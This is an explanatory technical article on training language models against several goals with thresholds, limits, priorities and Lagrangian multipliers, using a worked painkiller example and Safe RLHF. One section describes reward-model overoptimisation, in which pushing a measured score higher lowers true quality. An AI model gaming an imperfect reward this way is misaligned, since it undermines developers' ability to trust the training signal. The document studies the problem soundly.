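# Training language models on several goals with thresholds and constraints

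## Rewards, several goals and the idea of good enough

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from large amounts of existing writing. Developers usually then train it further by having a second model score its responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. Most training of this kind aims for the highest possible score, but developers can instead set some goals as levels to reach or limits not to break. For example, a developer might want answers to be as helpful as possible while average harm stays under a set level, or to be helpful enough and safe enough, with no credit for exceeding either threshold. Economists and engineers used such goals long before language models existed.

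### Training on a score

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model writes back. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible response. These probabilities are its policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the field's terms with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts with a random policy and, over many rounds, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

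Nobody can write down the reward for a good answer to a medical question in one line, as a designer can for the thermostat, so developers learn it from judgements. People, or other AI systems, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which gives a score r(x, y) to response y for prompt x. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers y to y′ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))). Under this model, the judge picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two.

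This formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response for one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. That is harmless when the aim is to maximise the score, but it matters when a score of 3 counts as good enough, because comparisons within each prompt do not ensure that a 3 represents the same quality on every prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a random policy, whereas a language model already has abilities worth keeping, as Lambert points out. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy from before the training step, the reference model π₀, and charge the new policy π for moving away from it. The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that the new policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The standard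 objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the averages run over the training prompts and the policy's own responses. The number β is the price of departure. A large β holds the policy close to the reference model, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward.

This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy, here called q, is

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

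where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Putting that into the objective for a single prompt leaves

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy.

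Suppose the reference model gives a careless answer with probability 0.9 and a careful one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the careful answer's probability rises to 0.23. With β = 0.25 it is 0.86, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999. The careless answer never quite disappears, because any response the reference model could produce keeps some probability under q as long as its score is finite. A finite penalty can thus make a bad response extremely rare, which may satisfy a limit on the average but does not satisfy a limit that every response must meet.

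Developers cannot compute Z(x) directly, since the sum covers every possible text. Instead, they sample responses and adjust the model toward q in small steps. Other methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), use the formula for q to train the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Text generation as a decision process

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and choosing each token is a decision. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token produces the next state. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is zero at every step until the response ends, when it equals the reward model's score for the whole text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm in the KL penalty becomes a sum,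 and developers can apply the penalty token by token.

Lambert describes a coarser formulation, common in practice, in which the prompt is the state and the entire response is one action. The episode ends after the response, because the response does not determine the next prompt. Rewards are usually not discounted, so a reward at the end of a long response counts in full. For a single exchange, both formulations lead to the same objective. A conversation with several turns is a longer process, in which the user's replies are transitions outside the model's control.

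The token-level picture is more useful for describing methods that steer a model while it is writing, and for showing what a reward can depend on. A Markov reward is a number given at each step that depends only on the current state and action. Here the state contains everything written so far, so a score for the complete response is a Markov reward. The state does not contain the model's responses to other people's prompts, or the probability that it would have written something else. A limit on average behaviour depends on those other responses and probabilities.

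### Several goals at once

So far, one score has represented everything a developer wants, but developers usually have several goals. Answers should be useful, true, harmless and no longer than necessary, and programs should also run. These goals can conflict. A model that refuses every question about medicines will never give dangerous advice about them, but it will be useless to a nurse who needs to ask about them. A judge who picks the better of two responses has to weigh the goals anew for each pair, and another judge may weigh them differently. Some developers therefore train a separate scorer for each goal. Safe RLHF, for example, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

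The simplest way to bring the scores back together is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + …

The result is again a single reward, so the analysis above of the objective and its solution still applies. The weights set the exchange rates between goals. If helpfulness has weight 1 and safety has weight 2, two extra points of helpfulness make up for one lost point of safety at every level of safety, even those where most people would refuse the trade.

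Some options can be compared without an exchange rate between goals. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. Suppose four responses have helpfulness and safety scores of (9, 2), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (2, 9). The response scoring (6, 6) dominates the one scoring (5, 5), so the front consists of (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9). Moving along the front improves one score but lowers the other. Policies also have a front, based on their average scores. If all the weights are positive, the option with the highest weighted sum is on the front, because any option that dominated it would have a higher total. The weights determine which option on the front is chosen. Equal weights favour (6, 6), with a total of 12 against 11 for each of the other two, while doubling the weight on safety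 moves the choice to (2, 9).

Often nobody has a good basis for choosing those weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, machine-learning practitioners who lack a sound way to combine their measures commonly optimise one and require only an acceptable level of the rest. For instance, they may maximise a classifier's accuracy while setting acceptable levels for its false positive rate, coverage and running time.

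### Satisficing

The idea of an acceptable level as a standard for rational choice comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon traced it to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The heads of the school board and the city's public works department, which ran the playgrounds jointly, seemed to agree on the objectives but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal returns on the two. They could not, because they had no measure of either return and disagreed about what a playground was for. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

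Simon turned this observation into a theory in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956. The first, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, began with the "economic man" of textbooks, who can value every outcome, rank them all consistently, and attach either certainty or a probability to each. Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do such computations, or could. He wanted to replace this ideal with a kind of rational behaviour possible for a creature with limited information and computing power. In the 1956 paper, he argued that the creature's surroundings are often regular enough for simple mechanisms to do well.

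Simon's replacement divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory at a threshold called the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might set the level at $15,000 and take the first offer above it. Simon called this satisficing. With several goals, an option is satisfactory if it reaches the aspiration level for each one. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige needs to set four levels, but doesn't need to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. That was much of the method's appeal, since in Simon's view people do not generally have "a set of weights for comparing the components of a multiple pay-off".

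Under the rule, there may be several satisfactory options or none. If there are several, the chooser takes the first one found. If there are none, the chooser can search more widely or lower the aspiration level. Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when good options are scarce and rise when they are plentiful. The paper also compared the rule with linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under constraints. In linear programming, finding a plan that meets all the constraints is a separate computation from finding the best such plan, and a required pay-off is one more constraint. Accepting a good-enough option can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried searching for good-enough moves in two middle-game chess positions, where looking sixteen moves ahead means about 10²⁴ legal sequences, and had to examine fewer than 100.

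A two-valued scale rates offers of $16,000 and $25,000 the same if both are satisfactory, although $25,000 is better. Simon replied that a seller often has to accept or refuse one offer before seeing the next, and that the scale may be a fair approximation where each extra dollar matters less than the last.

A deeper objection is that a satisficer is only a maximiser who counts the cost of looking. The economist George Stigler described search this way in 1961, using the example of a used-car buyer who keeps looking until the cost of another search equals the expected gain. Simon had already worked out a maximising version of the house sale in the appendix to the 1955 paper. In that version, the lowest price worth accepting today equals the amount the seller can expect by refusing today and acting optimally from tomorrow. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere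 between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On day three the seller takes any offer, for an average of $15,000, so on day two any offer above $15,000 is worth taking. A seller who waits until day two can therefore expect $16,250, which is the lowest price worth accepting on day one.

Both kinds of seller end up with a threshold. The maximiser calculates it from the probabilities of all future offers, while the satisficer starts with a high price and adjusts it according to the offers that come in, "without ever making probability calculations". In the lecture, Simon granted that aspiration levels which adapt for long enough might end up where the maximiser's calculation would have put them, but his point was that people could choose sensibly without doing the calculation.

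The distinction also matters for machines because subtracting a search cost from a score still leaves a single number to maximise, and a strange option with a high enough score will outweigh the cost. With a fixed aspiration level, that option has no advantage over any other satisfactory one. However, a threshold in the reward does not by itself produce a satisficer. The thermostat's reward has only two values, but an algorithm trained on it will keep optimising for more time within two degrees of the target, even if 99% of the time would have been enough.

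### Overoptimisation

Simon's chooser settles for good enough because computation is scarce. Language model developers have a different reason to settle, since they cannot fully trust the score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a fall in the true reward caused by pushing the measured reward higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) studied it by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training policies against imperfect copies of it. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning, the score followed the curve d · (a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point and a and b are fitted constants, so the peak lies at d = exp(a/b − 1). A KL penalty did not measurably improve the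 gold score reached at a given KL divergence. Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that a curve of the same form fitted DPO-style methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. If a score is informative only up to some level, one remedy is to stop rewarding anything above it. That level is hard to find, because there is no gold score to check against outside such experiments.

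## Weighted sums, limits, priorities and targets compared on one example

Suppose a user asks how to combine two painkillers, and a model can give only three responses. Response A gives exact doses and timings, B explains the general rules and the main dangers, and C declines to answer. A reward model gives each response a helpfulness score h, and a cost model gives it a harm score c. The pairs (h, c) are (10, 1) for A, (4, 0.5) for B and (0, 0) for C. The more helpful responses also have higher harm scores, so no response dominates another and all three are on the Pareto front. The choice among them depends on the form of the objective.

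A policy here is three probabilities that add up to one. The table lists the best policy under each form of objective, before any KL penalty.

| Objective | Best policy | Mean helpfulness | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, harm weight λ below 10 | always A | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, λ above 10 | always C | 0 | 0 |
| Average harm at most 0.5 | half A, half C | 5 | 0.5 |
| Harm of every response at most 0.5 | always B | 4 | 0.5 |
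| Strict priority to low harm | always C | 0 | 0 |
| Priority to harm up to a threshold of 0.5, response by response | always B | 4 | 0.5 |
| The same priority, applied to averages | half A, half C | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mean helpfulness of exactly 4 | always B, or 40% A and 60% C, among others | 4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

### Weighted sums

The weighted sum puts a price λ on each unit of harm. The aim is to maximise

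E[h(y) − λ · c(y)].

A scores 10 − λ, B scores 4 − λ/2 and C scores 0. A scores highest when λ is below 10, and C scores highest when λ is above 10. B never scores highest, because the average of A's and C's scores is 5 − λ/2, one point more than B's score, so at least one of them beats B whatever λ is.

On a graph of helpfulness against harm, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so weighted sums cannot find it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that they miss every solution off the convex hull of the Pareto front. If the policy may choose at random, however, B is no longer on the front, because tossing a coin between A and C gives a mean helpfulness of 5 and a mean harm of 0.5, which dominates always giving B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that weighted sums can find every policy on the front once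 random policies are included. Never getting B is therefore no loss to a developer who cares only about averages, but it is a loss to one who cares what each user receives, since B is the only response that gives some help without the full harm of A.

A value of λ can also make a policy on the front optimal without selecting it over other policies. At λ = 10, every mix of A and C scores zero, so the even mix only ties for best. At λ = 9.99 the best policy always chooses A, and at λ = 10.01 it always chooses C, so no value of λ singles out the even mix.

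### Limits on the average and on each response

With an average limit b, we maximise E[h(y)] subject to E[c(y)] ≤ b. All three responses satisfy h ≤ 10c, so mean helpfulness is at most ten times mean harm. When b = 0.5, mean helpfulness therefore cannot exceed 5. Only an even mix of A and C reaches 5, because h = 10c holds for both of them but not for B.

In training, the average usually runs over prompts as well as responses, so a policy can meet the limit without any randomness. It could always give the most harmful response to half of the prompts and refuse the other half. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, compared average limits with limits on each training example. In their safety task, the per-example limits set a minimum probability of refusal for every unsafe prompt. Over the worst 5% of test cases, the constraint's value averaged 0.31 under an average limit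 and 0.09 under the per-example limits (higher is worse). Even per-example limits apply to probabilities, so a bad response can still appear sometimes.

A per-response limit rules that out. Training maximises E[h(y)] subject to c(y) ≤ b for every response y that the policy could produce. Setting b = 0.5 excludes A and leaves B as the most helpful response. Always giving B causes the same mean harm as the even mix and lowers mean helpfulness by one point, but nobody is ever shown A.

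Limiting each response instead of the average lowers the best mean helpfulness by an amount that depends on the limit, b. Under an average limit, the best mean helpfulness is 10b for any b between 0 and 1. Under a per-response limit, it is 0 until b reaches 0.5, then 4 until b reaches 1. At b = 0.9, it is 9 under the average limit and 4 under the per-response limit.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) applies an average limit to a set-up much like this one. It scores a few candidate responses by how much more helpful and how much riskier each is than a safe fallback, such as a refusal. It then uses linear programming to find the most helpful mix whose average extra risk stays within a cap. With C as the fallback and a cap of 0.5, the most helpful mix allowed is the even mix of A and C.

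They compared this rule with a filter that discards every candidate above a risk threshold and keeps the most helpful of the rest. The test used 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 ready-made responses, and both rules used the same risk scores from a safety classifier. For 419 instructions, the mix chose a response that people had judged safe, while the filter did so for 338 at its best threshold. The mix's advantage came from safe responses with uncertain scores, which the classifier had given a 10% to 50% chance of being unsafe. When the scores are exact, as in the example, mixing instead brings A back into consideration.

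Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also suggest a version without randomness, which always gives the most probable response in the mix. This version can exceed the cap. With a cap of 0.6, the best mix is 60% A and 40% C, so the user would always get A, whose harm is 1.

### Priority orders

Under a strict priority order, the policy must first make mean harm as low as possible, and helpfulness only separates policies that tie on harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines this order for lists of scores by comparing the first score that differs, starting with the most important goal. C wins because its harm is lowest. It would still win against a fourth response with helpfulness 9 and harm 0.001. Scores from a trained model rarely tie exactly, so the second goal hardly ever counts. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend such orders only for goals that nobody may trade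 off, and grant that these may be uncommon in practice.

Strict orders have a technical advantage over average limits. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a strict order, every finite decision process with discounting has a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting state. With average limits, the best policy may have to randomise, as the even mix of A and C does, and may depend on where the process starts.

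Thresholds make the priority order less strict. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) gives every goal except the last a threshold τ and replaces its score u with min(u, τ) before comparing. Options that reach the threshold therefore tie on that goal. If the safety score is the negative of harm, −c, and its threshold is −0.5, A keeps its score of −1, while B and C both get −0.5. B and C tie on safety, ahead of A, and B wins because it is more helpful than C.

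That calculation compared single responses. Comparing policies by their average scores gives a different winner, because an even mix of A and C also averages −0.5 on safety and beats B on helpfulness by 5 to 4. Any objective that applies a nonlinear function to a score, such as clipping, requires the same choice between evaluating averages and evaluating single responses. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) write these two options as u(E[r]) and E[u(r)], where r is the list of scores, E takes the average and u turns the list into a single value. They recommend u(E[r]) when the average over many episodes matters and E[u(r)] when the outcome of each episode matters.

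Papers on language models describe both strict and thresholded orders as priorities. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) define "priority alignment" as reaching a safety threshold before optimising helpfulness, which favours B over C if the harm threshold is 0.5. But their training pairs follow a strict order, in which the safer response wins and helpfulness only breaks ties, so the pairs favour C over B. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a "safe-first" comparison method in which the more helpful response wins if both are harmless. This rule favours B over C if harmless means a harm score of 0.5 or less.

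### Targets and intervals

An objective can also be to hit a target value t by minimising |E[h(y)] − t|, which penalises overshooting as much as falling short. With t = 4, the model can hit the target by always giving B, or by giving A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Many policies in between also hit the target. They give A with probability p, where p is at most 0.4, B with probability 1 − 2.5p, and C otherwise. Their mean harm is 0.5 − 0.25p, which falls from 0.5 when the policy always gives B to 0.4 for the mix of 40% A and 60% C. The developer needs a second criterion to choose among these policies. Minimising mean harm leads to the mix of A and C, while minimising the worst harm any user could meet leads to always giving B.

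Scoring each response separately removes the ambiguity. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a score of this kind for agents that should not over-optimise, equal to minus the distance between the total reward and the target. The average score is 0 for always giving B and −4.8 for the 40/60 mix of A and C, because A misses the target by 6 and C by 4.

A target can be a range instead of a single value. *One Model for All* (2026) describes a training method that allows a tolerance φ around chosen average scores. The penalty is zero when the mean squared distance from those averages is at most φ, and it grows as the distance rises above φ. Suppose the chosen averages are 4 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harm. The 40/60 mix matches them exactly, while B is 0.1 too high on harm, a mean squared distance of 0.005. If φ is 0.01, neither is penalized. Besides this penalty, the method's objective pushes all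 the scores up.

An interval can also have only one limit, such as helpfulness of at least 4 and harm of at most 0.5. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) applies Simon's rule for several goals to a learner that repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. If an option's mean reward falls short of a threshold, each pick of that option adds the shortfall to the loss. B reaches both thresholds and adds no loss. The even mix also meets both on average, but over 100 picks, its picks of A would add a loss of 25 on harm and its picks of C would add 200 on helpfulness.

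### Adding the KL penalty

The KL penalty changes these answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a general form in which the policy maximises a weighted sum of some goals, minus a KL penalty, while meeting limits on the averages of the others. Each limit has a multiplier, and once the multipliers are fixed, the problem is an ordinary weighted sum. The exact solution from the previous section then applies, with h − λc as the reward.

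Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, with β = 1 and λ = 10. The rewards are 0, −1 and 0, so the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : e⁻¹ : 1, or about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Mean harm is exactly 0.5, because A and C are equally likely and their harms average 0.5, which is also B's harm. Mean helpfulness is about 4.84. The policy meets the average limit even though it gives the most harmful response 42% of the time.

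No other policy within the limit scores higher on helpfulness minus the KL penalty. This follows from subtracting 10 · (E[c] − 0.5) from the objective. The term is zero or negative for any policy that meets the limit, so subtracting it cannot lower the total. The policy above has the highest total after the subtraction, and its own term is zero, so the subtraction leaves its total unchanged. The even mix of A and C has a higher mean helpfulness of 5, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the policy above.

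The penalty also removes the jump at λ = 10. Mean harm is about 0.70 at λ = 9 and 0.30 at λ = 11, so a training algorithm can approach the limit by adjusting λ gradually.

To enforce a per-response limit, the developer must set A's probability to zero and divide the rest between B and C in the ratio e⁴ : 1, which gives B about 98%. No finite λ can do this, because A always keeps some probability. No finite λ can enforce an average limit of zero either, because only the policy that always gives C meets it. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit. For a limit of 0.5, always giving C is such a policy.

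### When the limits conflict

A harm limit is easy to meet when the model can refuse. In Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's method, the fallback adds no risk, so at least one choice always stays under the cap. Limits can conflict when meeting one makes another harder to meet. Suppose the developer wants a mean helpfulness of at least 6 and a mean harm of at most 0.5. Mean helpfulness cannot exceed ten times mean harm, so a policy that meets the harm limit has a mean helpfulness of at most 5, and no policy can meet both limits.

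A weighted sum still produces an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong. With average limits there is no solution, and an algorithm that raises the multiplier on each broken limit would keep raising the multipliers indefinitely. If the same limits apply to every response, no response meets them all.

A priority order with thresholds can still rank the policies. Tercan and Prabhu describe a procedure that starts with the most important limit and adds the others in order until they can no longer all hold. If harm comes first, the best policy is the even mix of A and C, with a helpfulness of 5. If helpfulness comes first, the best policy is 60% A and 40% C, with a harm of 0.6.

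Tercan and Prabhu also distinguish a threshold from slack, which is an allowance measured from the best achievable value. "Within 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" is slack. At least one option always falls within the slack, but the standard drops when the options are poor. If the least harmful response to a prompt had a harm of 0.6, no response would meet a threshold of 0.5, but responses with a harm of up to 0.7 would fall within a slack of 0.1.

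An unreachable target causes a subtler failure. If the target for mean helpfulness is 12, the policy that comes closest always gives A. That policy also maximises helpfulness, even though the target was meant to discourage maximising.

Another remedy is to loosen the limits and penalize the loosening. Hounie and colleagues replace a limit ε with ε + u, where training chooses the allowance u for each example and the penalty grows with u². In the conflict above, suppose the harm limit rises by u and the helpfulness requirement falls by v, with a penalty of u² + v². The limits become compatible when 10u + v is at least 1, and the penalty is smallest at u = 0.099 and v = 0.0099. The harm limit rises by about a fifth, to 0.599, while the helpfulness requirement falls only from 6 to 5.99. The harm limit loosens more because harm has the smaller numerical scale, so the penalty brings back the exchange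 rate that limits were supposed to avoid. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to average limits. There, the best allowance is proportional to the limit's multiplier, so the limits that most constrain the objective loosen most.

In the safety experiment by Hounie and colleagues, a classifier rated 96% of responses to a set of safety test prompts harmless when training enforced the limits on individual examples without relaxation. When training could relax the limits, the share fell to 77% with a high penalty for relaxation and 60% with a lower one. But the relaxed models stayed closer to the original model on ordinary instructions, with KL divergences of 0.12 and 0.087 respectively, compared with 0.2 without relaxation.

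### When it is unclear which limits apply

So far, the example has assumed that the developer knows which limits matter. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that many failures of AI systems come from pursuing the wrong objective for the situation. In their scheme, a system first works out which constraints are active, then discards every action that breaks one, and finally picks the best remaining action by softer preferences such as helpfulness and style. If a harm limit of 0.5 is active, the scheme is the same as the per-response limit in the example and selects B.

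Zhou and colleagues say that the system may need to ask for clarification, refuse, state its uncertainty, request confirmation or refer the matter to a person instead of answering directly. This applies if no action passes, if the system cannot tell whether one passes, or if it does not know which constraints apply. These alternatives can resolve a conflict only if the developer exempts them from some of the requirements. For example, refusing does not resolve the conflict if every response must score at least 6 for helpfulness.

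Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum can fail whatever its weights if the right ranking depends on context missing from the scores. Suppose a hospital pharmacist and an anonymous member of the public both ask the painkiller question, and the three responses have the same scores each time. If the harm limit applies only to the public, A is right for the pharmacist and B for the other user. A weighted sum that depends only on the scores must rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. The same is true of a fixed limit, priority order or target, or any other rule that takes only the scores as input. The remedy is to include the missing context, and Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score may work if it takes that context into account.

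They propose three tests of whether a single score is adequate for a given use. First, the score's ranking of actions should agree closely with human or institutional judgement. Second, choosing the top-scoring action should rarely break an active constraint. Third, neither the agreement nor the rate of broken constraints should worsen by more than a set amount under stress, for example when users try to trick the system.

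Asking the user a clarifying question can be worthwhile even if it lowers helpfulness by one point. Suppose the limit applies with probability p. Always giving B is safe in either case and scores 4. Asking first, then giving B if the limit applies and A if it doesn't, scores 4p + 10(1 − p) − 1 on average, which is more than 4 whenever p is below 5/6. This assumes that the user answers truthfully, but a member of the public could claim to be a pharmacist.

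The scheme depends heavily on recognising the situation correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the system mistakes a dangerous request for a casual one, the constraints stay off, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it refuses needlessly. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it is still unclear how often a real system would make either mistake. They suggest measuring this with pairs of nearly identical requests, such as one to summarise the user's own document and one to summarise a document containing someone else's private data.

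## Training with adjustable penalties for broken limits

In the painkiller example, we could calculate the right penalty per unit of harm by hand. In real training, nobody knows this penalty in advance. A common approach is to start with a guess for the penalty, called the multiplier, then raise it while the model's average harm is above the limit and lower it when the average falls below.

### From a limit to a price

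Let J_R(π) be the average reward of policy π, less any KL penalty, and let J_C(π) be its average cost. The aim is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b. The Lagrangian combines the two in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The original problem is equivalent to finding the policy for which the lowest value of L over all allowed λ is as high as possible. If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R(π). If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. The best policy by this measure is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

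Training reverses the order by first searching for the best policy at a given λ, then for the λ that makes the resulting value smallest. Both orders give the same value if policies can choose actions at random and Slater's condition holds. The reversed order is easier because each search for a policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc.

To see how λ should move, let D(λ) be the highest value of L at a given λ. The slope of D is b − J_C(π_λ), where π_λ is the best policy at that λ. (The best policy also shifts when λ changes, but L is flat around its maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect.) Making D smaller therefore means raising λ when the average cost is above b and lowering it when the cost is below b:

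λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C − b)),

where α is the step size.

Slater's condition also bounds the optimal multiplier, λ*. Suppose a safe policy has an average cost ξ below the limit and a reward of J₀, while the best reward within the limit is J*. At λ*, D equals J*. D is also at least J₀ + λ*ξ, the value of L for the safe policy, so λ* is at most (J* − J₀)/ξ. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) uses this bound to cap the multiplier during training. In the painkiller example without a KL penalty, always declining to answer has a harm 0.5 below the limit and a helpfulness of 0, and the best helpfulness within the limit is 5. The bound is therefore 10, which is the multiplier at which the best policy switched from A to C.

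### One pass through the loop

In each pass, the current model samples responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model and the cost model score every response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the model to make responses with a high r − λc more likely, while limiting how much one update can change their probabilities. Finally, the program averages the costs and updates λ.

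The table shows three updates in the painkiller example, with a harm limit of 0.5, a step size of 2 and a starting multiplier of 8. As before, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and β is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the policy moves all the way to the optimum for the current λ at each update.

| Pass | λ | Mean helpfulness | Mean harm | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
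| 1 | 8.00 | 8.30 | 0.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 8.68 | 7.38 | 0.75 | 9.18 |
| 3 | 9.18 | 6.51 | 0.67 | 9.51 |

The steps shrink as harm approaches the limit, and λ settles at 10. When the exact best policy is available in this way, a developer can find the multiplier before training the model. In the usual loop, the policy takes only a small step before λ changes again, so each is always adjusted to an outdated version of the other.

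### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models. Its training data kept human judgements of helpfulness and harm separate. The labelling scheme came from BeaverTails, an earlier question-and-answer dataset by an overlapping team. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer ranks as more helpful than a refusal but less harmless.

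Annotators also agreed with each other more often when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when asked for one overall preference.

The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way. The cost model needed something more, because comparisons do not fix a zero, and a limit on cost means little without one. Dai and colleagues used the safe and unsafe labels to supply it. For a pair in which judges found y₁ more harmful than y₂, the cost model C minimises

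−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and each s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance that a judge would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

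Dai and colleagues first required the cost C(y) to be at most 0 for every response, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The average does not determine the share of unsafe answers. For example, a model can average −3 with 10% of its answers unsafe, if those have a cost of +6 and the rest have a cost of −4.

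Their multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (J_C − b).

In the third round, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. An average cost of −1 would raise λ to 1.083, and an average cost of −4 would lower it to 0.961. In practice, the program used a moving average of recent costs so that one unusual batch would not change λ too much.

The policy update divides the combined score by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not produce huge steps. The KL penalty is not divided, which limits how far raising λ can lower the average cost. As λ grows, the best policy approaches one proportional to π₀ · exp(−2C/β), whose average cost is the lowest that any multiplier can reach. This limit is unlikely to matter with the paper's β of 0.1, because one extra point of cost makes a response about 500 million times less likely under that policy.

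Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gives both safe and unsafe answers, and trained it in three rounds. In each round, they sampled three to six answers per prompt, had the answers labelled, fitted reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round, they also tried to provoke unsafe answers from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference.

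The final model, Beaver-v3, gave unsafe answers to 2.45% of the evaluation prompts, according to human labels, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Human judges and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 led Alpaca-7B by 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. In GPT-4's comparisons, it led by 245 and 268 points. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning between 80% and 89% of comparisons. Some evaluation prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, so the 2.45% rate may not hold for new kinds of attack.

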